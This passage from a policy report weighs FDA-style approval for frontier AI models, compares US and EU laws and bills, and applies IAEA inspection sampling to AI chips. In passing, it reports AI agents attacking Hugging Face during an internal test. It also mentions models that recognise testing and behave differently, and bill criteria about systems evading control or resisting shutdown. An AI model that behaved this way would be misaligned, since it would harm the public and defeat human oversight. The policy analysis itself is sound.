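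Most AI tests are surrogates too. A model that solves hacking exercises in a simulated network would probably be useful to a real attacker, but nobody can confirm this by letting it attack real hospitals. An AI regulator would often have to base its final decision on the kind of evidence that the FDA treats as provisional.

Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A large drug trial gives a fair idea of how often side effects will occur, because they affect patients more or less by chance. But a low failure rate among a model's ordinary users shows little about what criminals will find when they deliberately search for questions that get past its protections. The regulator would have to employ people to attack the model, which has no close parallel in a drug trial.

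Weighing benefits against risks would also be more controversial for AI models than for drugs. A cancer patient who risks a drug's side effects also stands to benefit from it. With a frontier model, the developer and its customers may get most of the benefit, while an attack that uses the model could kill people who have never used it. AI Now wants developers to prove that their products are both effective and safe, which makes sense for software that reads medical scans. But whether faster programming is worth a slightly higher chance of an epidemic is a political question, which the House of Commons committee would give to ministers. Copying the FDA exactly would leave many such judgements to officials.

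### Models that change after approval

Each tablet of an approved drug has the same ingredients, but a developer can change an AI model overnight by training it further, altering its filters or connecting it to new tools. The version people use may then differ from the one the regulator approved. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 after AISI tested it, although the changes were meant to make the model safer.

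A regulator could approve some changes in advance, as the FDA already does for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly wants AI developers to declare the changes they plan or can foresee.

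Such a plan would work well for a narrow change, such as a new filter for questions about explosives. Further training is harder to cover because it can improve skills the developer did not intend to improve, so a description of the intended changes would not be enough. The plan would need to require new tests of dangerous abilities after every round of further training, and a full review if the results exceeded an agreed limit.

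### Harm before any sale

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested inside OpenAI at the time. Hinton's rule, as he described it on the podcast, applies only to releases, so it would not have covered that test. Thieves could also steal a finished model before its release, and a developer could use a dangerous one internally for months.

The drug system offers part of an answer, since the FDA controls trials in people long before a company sells anything. Salvador's permission to train would extend this principle to AI, and one of its main purposes is to ensure that a data centre is secure before it holds a model worth stealing. AI Now notes that the FDA's approval power takes effect when a company markets a drug. An AI law would therefore have to cover internal use explicitly, because a developer that uses a model only for its own research isn't marketing it.

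Lorica sees some sense in requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor. He is less convinced by proposals that the public should use the model for three to nine months first. Public use might reveal little about the risk of giving the model access to the company's research tools and training systems. It would also expose customers to the model to find out whether the developer's own staff could use it safely. Drug trials start with a few people whom doctors watch most closely, and an AI regulator should likewise require use by a small, closely monitored group before use by the public.

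A permission rule works only if the regulator knows about the training run. Very large runs are hard to hide because they need expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Smaller ones are easier to conceal, and compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Salvador notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) had outscored Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion, on a widely used test. The regulator would therefore have to revise its threshold regularly and have the power to review smaller models with unusual abilities.

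### Copies that nobody can recall

In 1937 the FDA's staff could collect the remaining bottles of sulfanilamide because customers could not make perfect copies at home. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so a withdrawal order would remove only the copies held by people willing to obey it.

Approval before release matters more for open-weight models than for drugs, because a published model may be impossible to recall. Hosting websites could take down known copies, but private copies would remain. A regulator could ask for stronger evidence before publication and test the model as a criminal would use it, with its protections removed and after some further training. It could also have the developer first offer the model as an online service, which the developer can still switch off.

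Foreign models would be harder to keep out than foreign drugs. Customs officers can stop a shipment of unapproved pills, but people can download a model from abroad. AISI has found that the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a purely national rule might gain little time. Banks and hospitals would probably obey a ban on unapproved models, but criminals would not. Even so, a few months may be enough to fix the worst flaws in important software, and the delay would last longer if other countries adopted similar rules.

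### The cost to smaller companies

If approval cost a billion dollars, only the richest companies could afford it. Alan al-Qareh, a technology writer quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي*, expects an FDA for AI to be disastrous for start-ups and to leave the market to a few giants. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, American critics of AI licensing quoted by AI Now, predict technological stagnation. AI Now supports stronger regulation but agrees that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition among drug companies. Large companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. AI Now notes that Microsoft lobbied for AI licences and that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed them to the US Senate in 2023.

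The effect on smaller companies depends largely on who needs approval. Salvador's threshold would exempt companies that train smaller models, and companies above it already spend far more on training than most start-ups could raise. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on an approved model would not have to repeat the tests for biological weapons. The Ada Lovelace Institute also proposes lighter requirements and help with compliance for smaller companies with fewer users. But a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model, so the regulator should base exemptions on what the model can do as well as the company's size.

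Hinton's billion dollars is a poor estimate of the cost for AI, because much of the expense of a drug comes from treating and following thousands of patients for years. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the most demanding AI audits they describe would cost several million dollars a year. Developers would also lose sales during a delay, and those losses could easily exceed the cost of the tests.

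Al-Qareh would instead make developers buy insurance and pay for the damage they cause. Insurers would examine each model and charge more for dangerous ones, with no need for a government agency. Lorica finds the idea interesting but doubts that insurers can price risks that have little history. Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because they have records of past fires. They have no such records of AI systems starting epidemics, and the damages could exceed anything an insurer or a developer could pay. Insurance could help with more ordinary harms, but approval is better suited to rare disasters whose victims nobody could compensate afterwards.

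The regulator would also be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares regulating AI to regulating nuclear and aviation safety. In 2023 Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and its aviation regulator over 1,000, whereas AISI has just over 100 technical staff. There are few frontier developers, so the caseload would be manageable at first, but each case would need specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

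### A ten-month review when the leader changes every seven weeks

According to the research group Epoch AI, the leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A ten-month review lasts about 43 weeks, so the lead would change roughly six times before the regulator decided. The FDA takes about a year to review a drug with a new ingredient, and the lead would change about seven times in that period. It would change nearly four times even during a six-month priority review.

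These figures are rough. With a median of seven weeks, half of all leaders last longer, some perhaps much longer. If a few long leads raised the average to 12 weeks, for example, a ten-month review would span three or four changes. But al-Qareh's objection that a model would be out of date by the time the regulator approved it would still apply. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, a gap about half as long as a standard FDA review.

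If every leading developer spent ten months in review, customers would get each generation of models later, but no developer would fall behind the others because of it. The lead would also change hands less often if the regulator approved fewer models. This argument fails if foreign developers can release their models at once, or if developers use their unapproved models internally to build the next ones, keeping the latest technology for themselves while everyone else waits.

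Copying the whole drug approval process would take far too long. The three phases of human trials alone usually last two years or more. In the same podcast, Hinton guessed that the situation might become much worse within a year or two, according to ITHome's *“AI 教父”辛顿提议 AI 行业建立 FDA 式审批机制*. If he is right, a model that entered the full process today could still be in trials when that happens. His proposal makes sense only if he means to copy the FDA's burden of proof but not its timetable.

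A staged review would save much of the time. The regulator could examine the developer's plans before training, agree on the tests during training and check early versions as they appeared, leaving only the final tests and the decision for when the model was finished. Judging by how long AISI's tests take, most models would need weeks of testing rather than ten months, although a legally binding decision would take longer than a research report.

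If the regulator and developers agreed in advance on plans for changes, developers would not need a full review of every update. The regulator could then concentrate on new generations of models and on updates that crossed a capability threshold. It could also let a small group of network defenders use a model while it continued the review for general release. Even Lorica accepts short delays to complete safety tests as a reasonable compromise.

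A fast review would still need a deadline, and the law would have to settle what happens if the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 American law, the company could then start selling, so an overworked official could let a dangerous product through by doing nothing. The 1962 rule, which keeps a product off the market until the regulator decides, is safer for AI. But it would let an understaffed regulator block a useful model indefinitely, and developers would soon offer to pay for more reviewers in return for quicker decisions, as drug companies did in 1992.

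## Which laws and bills would give a regulator power over AI developers?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as drug companies have had to do for new drugs since 1962. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model already on sale. American states can fine developers for breaking disclosure rules, and several bills in Congress would let federal officials or judges stop a dangerous model. Under most of these laws and bills, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous.

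How close each law or bill comes to creating an FDA-style regulator depends partly on who may test a model, who may stop it, what they must prove, how fast they can act and who pays the testers.

### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Salvador's proposal. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

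The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

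But developers don't need the Commission's permission to start selling, so a dangerous model could be in use for months while officials build their case. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to tell whether it would force a leading American model off the European market.

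### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a report on how they assessed its risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but no state official has a right to test a model or block its release.

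New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related frontier safety laws. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to Business Today, technology companies complain that differing state rules are expensive to follow, but most Democrats in Congress don't want to weaken those rules.

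### Voluntary checks in Washington

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, started as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, hopes that an AI bill dating from the summer will pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January. It would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). This annual sum is about ten times CAISI's present budget and somewhat more than AISI's. The money would make CAISI better at testing models, but CAISI would still need a right of access to them.

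On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". A company can refuse to show its external auditor a document without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a promise. The accord left room for later regulation, and the companies will find it harder to argue against compulsory audits after accepting voluntary ones.

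### How the US government stopped a model without a regulator

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, relied on export controls rather than an AI law. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, which is why the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies.

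The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a model if it has power over the company. But export controls are a poor tool for safety because they are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon is also dangerous when Americans use it.

The government had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outsiders may therefore have wondered whether the June order was about safety or part of a dispute with the company. An approval law can't remove that suspicion entirely, but it can require officials to apply the same published test to every developer.

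### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training, and places greater duties on larger developers.

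The strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO could see unredacted records, examine systems and talk to staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the government at the same time. Its work would cover models the company uses only internally.

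IVOs would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This is close to the FDA's test for a drug, but a bad report would not keep the model off the market. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the problem. The IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on whether this was enough, and the government would also receive that opinion. The bill itself does not fine developers for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, although later regulations might make some of them compulsory.

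To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. The bill would cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does.

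An IVO that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could skip the usual warning if the danger was too urgent to allow one. This provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Courts could not review the provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

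Which models the power covers depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if nobody is about to misuse it, so the power covers most dangerous models. A developer would argue that it covers only those close to causing a disaster. Judges would probably have to decide between these readings.

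The bill's size thresholds leave a gap, because the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework apply only to companies with both high spending and substantial revenue. A company that spent $20 billion on a model, used it only for its own research and had almost no revenue would be exempt. It would still have to report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours, and the Secretary could still stop its work.

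The bill also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. It tries to limit the damage in three ways. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. But the bill also makes IVOs almost immune from lawsuits after a catastrophe, which may attract good auditors but removes one reason for them to be careful.

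The emergency power would be available as soon as the bill became law. The audits would start later, because the government would have about six months to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an IVO. For perhaps 18 months, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no licensed auditors to identify which ones to stop.

### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

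In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. The company confirmed this on 16 October. A spokesperson said the draft turned a policy framework the company had promoted since June into legal text, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

It uses the same numerical threshold as the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Developers could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would still want their clients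 to hire them again.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce officials could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger.

Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the FDA puts it on the company seeking approval. Suppose officials suspect that a new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. If the model needed approval like a drug, the developer would have to run the experiment before selling it. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would still have to test the model but could sell it even if the results were inconclusive. To stop the developer, the government would need convincing evidence of an imminent disaster.

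Requiring the evaluator, the department and the judge to agree would also reduce the number of dangerous models the government stops. If each recognised four out of five dangerous models, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would recognise only about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice they would share evidence and therefore many of the same mistakes, so the loss would probably be smaller. The same requirement would also protect safe models. If each wrongly condemned one safe model in five, again with unrelated mistakes, all three would condemn less than 1 per cent of safe models.

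Whether the judge is a good idea depends on whether it is worse to wrongly permit a release or to wrongly block one. For a model that might help start an epidemic, wrongly permitting it is worse, so the burden should be on the developer. The judge makes more sense as protection against a government that uses safety as an excuse to punish a company. A court need not be slow, because federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day when they have to.

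The FRONTIER Act also requires the government to prove the danger, but lets it stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, which is safer in an emergency. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Both texts would also prevent other parts of the federal government from stopping a model on their own. Anthropic has an interest in this rule after its experience in June. The FRONTIER Act's version applies to the president too, but only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the action. A government that wanted to repeat the June order could try to avoid the rule by saying that it was keeping technology from foreign rivals.

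Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if its bill counts as strong, which is doubtful because officials would need a judge to stop a model.

### Bills that would test first, ban or switch off

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, looks much more like drug regulation. It would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the government for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. It has relevant experience because its laboratories design nuclear weapons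 and run some of the world's largest computers.

Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate, nobody could release an advanced system without meeting the developer's duties, which include handing over information about how the developer built and trained it. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the duties only require cooperation, so a developer could apparently take part in the tests, do badly and still release the model. The fine may also be too small, since a company earning $50 million a day from a new model could easily afford it.

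The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further than FDA-style regulation. A drug company can win FDA approval with good evidence, but the bill would ban the release of superintelligence regardless of the evidence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

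The ban's scope depends largely on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Current models already help with AI research, and some can break into poorly defended networks. If one criterion were enough, the ban might cover products already on sale. Lorica sees a similar problem in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve training software would count as recursive self-improvement, or having the agent run experiments and pick the best results.

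Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply after something had gone wrong. Large AI companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow or shut down a system, and could inspect its sites to check that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

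Its threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage would meet it, and some triggers require no damage, such as a system interfering with an attempt to shut it down. A company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

However, the bill does not cover incidents during structured testing, or systems that a company doesn't offer to others. OpenAI's unreleased agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have applied to that attack. The bill may also exempt the newest models. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from "the technology" in the previous calendar year, and if that means a particular model, a new model would be exempt because it had no sales the year before. The department could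 correct this in the detailed rules.

Unlike these bills, the ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed by House Republicans, would create an accident investigator for AI. It would set up a board within the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, that could investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board would have no power to regulate, and its findings would not expose anyone to legal liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. That protection might encourage engineers to speak frankly.

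### A regulator run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published another plan on 14 July 2026. He wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

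Thirty days would suit the pace of AI far better than a ten-month drug review. An industry body could also pay more than the civil service can, which would help it hire people who understand frontier models. But it would depend on money from the companies it tested. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage investments received top grades.

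FINRA tries to prevent this by giving members of the public more seats on its board than the industry has. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that public members can still develop conflicts of interest over time. It proposes using only non-industry money to write the safety standards, while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because helping to pay for equipment gives a company less influence over the result than helping to decide what counts as passing. The Council also warns that allied governments may not accept the judgments of an American industry body.

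### Which text comes closest to an FDA

The table compares the main laws and proposals with the FDA.

| Text | Who may test | Who may stop a model | Proof needed | Speed | Who pays the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for drugs | The company, with FDA checks | The FDA, by not approving | The company must show that benefits outweigh risks | Usually 6–10 months for review | The company pays for trials; taxes and industry fees pay for reviews |
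| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, after release | Serious, well-supported concern | No fixed period | The EU |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody by right | Nobody | None applies | 15 days for most incident reports | Developers, if they hire any |
| White House Accord | Internal and external auditors | Only the developer | None in law | No legal deadline | No legal rule |
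| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | No test required | Commerce Department | The government's judgement that foreign access should be limited | Immediate | No testers needed |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | Secretary of Commerce | The government must show imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate in an emergency | Developers |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A federal judge | The government must show imminent danger | 72 hours to report, then a court case | Developers may |
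| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, to check that a company has obeyed | Homeland Security | A listed incident has happened | 15 days to report; an order may come sooner | The government |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The law bars release by developers that don't cooperate | No pass mark | Testing before release | The government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A future agency | The law bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced work | No evidence would lift the ban on superintelligence | Until an agency exists, for other advanced work | Undecided |
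| FINRA-style body | The body itself | The body, once its review is compulsory | Undecided | Up to 30 days | The industry |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to the FDA model because it requires government testing before release, but it does not have an official judge the evidence and decide whether to allow the release. The FRONTIER Act sets a standard for that decision, that benefits must outweigh the risk of catastrophe, but does not require developers to meet it before they release a model. Congress could create something close to an FDA for AI by combining the two, so that no frontier model could go on sale until government testers found that it met the standard.

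### Since the November elections

Congress made little progress on AI bills before the midterm elections. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

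On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to a leadership post, wants to pass his kill switch bill before January and is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety, which plans to help write legislation.

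The Democrats will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House but probably not to make it law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the AI industry down. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would probably need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Some Republicans have supported proposals to restrain AI, but AP found no clear agreement on which ideas could become law or whether federal rules should replace state rules.

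States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships in November, which will give them 30, and took full control of six more states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar those states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting, but Trahan's revision would still let them set stricter rules than federal law.

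## How do IAEA inspections work, and what could be inspected in AI?

American and European laws apply only to developers that do business in America or Europe. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check what developers in the other country were doing. The IAEA has handled a similar problem since its first inspection in 1962 by counting nuclear material.

Specialised chips are the best candidate for an AI agency to count in place of nuclear material, because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model and only a few companies can make them. But inspectors cannot tell from a count what the chips are computing, and they have no tool for checking this that is as reliable as a radiation detector.

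### How the IAEA checks a country

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises accept inspections only under voluntary agreements. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

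A country first declares all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement with the IAEA takes effect. It also supplies the design of each nuclear plant, and inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes these and the later steps.

The agency then checks the accounts. Each plant records what it receives, produces, ships and discards, and inspectors compare those records with the country's reports and with the material on site. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the figures never match exactly because every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for" and investigates if it is too large for measurement error to explain.

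Suppose the error at a plant has a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the agency tolerates differences of up to three standard deviations. A loss of 8 kg would far exceed this 3 kg limit. At a larger plant with a standard deviation of 3 kg, the limit would be 9 kg, so 8 kg could disappear without triggering an alarm.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, the approximate amount with which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA also estimates that a well-prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium was still in used reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore have less time to notice that metal is missing.

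Inspectors also count and measure the material themselves. Radiation detectors and similar instruments can measure nuclear material to within 1 to 10 per cent, and laboratory analysis to within 0.1 to 1 per cent, according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal. Detectors are precise enough to expose a dummy fuel assembly, but inspectors may need laboratory analysis to show that a plant has removed a few per cent of the material from each of many containers.

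Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they can measure its contents less often. They also have to prevent "borrowing", in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. To do this, they may visit both plants at the same time or arrive at short notice on a random date. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, but it can make some routine visits without warning. To protect countries, the agreements cap the number of inspection days, at 50 a year for a reactor, and a country can refuse an individual inspector.

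These checks show whether a country's declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered secret nuclear work in countries that already had safeguards agreements, including Iraq. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025. Under the protocol, a country reports more about its nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also take environmental samples, because tiny particles may reveal hidden nuclear work.

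The Additional Protocol limits inspectors to selective visits, and to visit places away from nuclear sites they generally need a question or inconsistency to resolve. A country can also ask for "managed access", which lets it hide commercial secrets or sensitive designs as long as inspectors can still do their job.

If the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret work, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. That conclusion is a judgement based on everything the agency knows, and it depends on inspectors having access. In February 2026, for example, war stopped all their field work in Iran, according to a statement by the agency's director general (IAEA, 2026).

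*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Of this, €171.4 million is for nuclear verification, more than twice AISI's annual budget. The IAEA reports that it carried out over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites in 2024. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that members had still not paid €124.2 million of that year's contributions, nearly a third of the total.

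The number of inspectors is less certain. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts it at about 800. That would mean fewer than four field activities a year for each inspector, which seems low even if several people go on each visit, so the figure may include other staff.

### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors usually measure a random sample large enough to give them a good chance of finding at least one falsified item if a country has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material.

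Suppose a store contains N containers with equal amounts of plutonium, and a country would have to empty at least d of them to divert a significant quantity. Inspectors check n containers at random. Each empty container has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the check, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of failure that the inspectors are willing to accept, they set the two equal and solve for n:

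n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up.

For example, a store might have 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A country would have to empty four of them to divert 8 kg, so d = 4. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all four, b = 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.5623, and 200 × (1 − 0.5623) is about 87.5, so they have to check 88 containers.

The IAEA's "high" verification level is a 90 per cent chance of success. At the "medium" level of 50 per cent, inspectors would check 32 of the 200 containers, and at the "low" level of 20 per cent they would check only 11. Even the low level might deter a government that would suffer badly if inspectors caught it.

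The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for this store gives 87 containers instead of 88. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact method never saves more than three checks in cases relevant to IAEA safeguards.

The assumption that every container holds the same amount can matter more. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines what happens when the amounts vary. If a few containers held 4 kg each, a country could get its 8 kg from two of them, and inspectors would have to check 137.

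A country might instead take 100 g from each of 80 containers. A sample of six would then be enough, because it would very likely include an altered container. But a 5 per cent shortfall is within the error of many radiation detectors, so inspectors would have to send material from those six to a laboratory. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick, rough measurements and slow, precise ones.

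### The same calculation for AI chips

An AI agency could use the same formula. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, and a forbidden training run would need 1,000 of them. If inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the run, the formula gives 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)), or 230 checks. They would need to examine only about one chip in 435, because a violator would have to misuse 1,000 chips at once.

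This result depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the country has declared all its chips. If it kept another 1,000 in a warehouse and used those for the forbidden run, inspectors could check all 100,000 declared chips and find no trace of it.

The calculation also assumes that a check always reveals misuse. If a check revealed it only half the time, inspectors would need about 460 checks, and if only one time in ten, about 2,300. A container that is missing plutonium stays that way until someone refills it, but an operator can stop a forbidden program before the inspector arrives. A useful check would therefore have to show what the chip had done over the previous weeks or months, using a record that the operator could not alter.

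The number of checks also rises quickly if a forbidden run needs fewer chips.

| Chips needed for the forbidden run | Checks among 100,000 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,277 |
| 10 | 20,568 |

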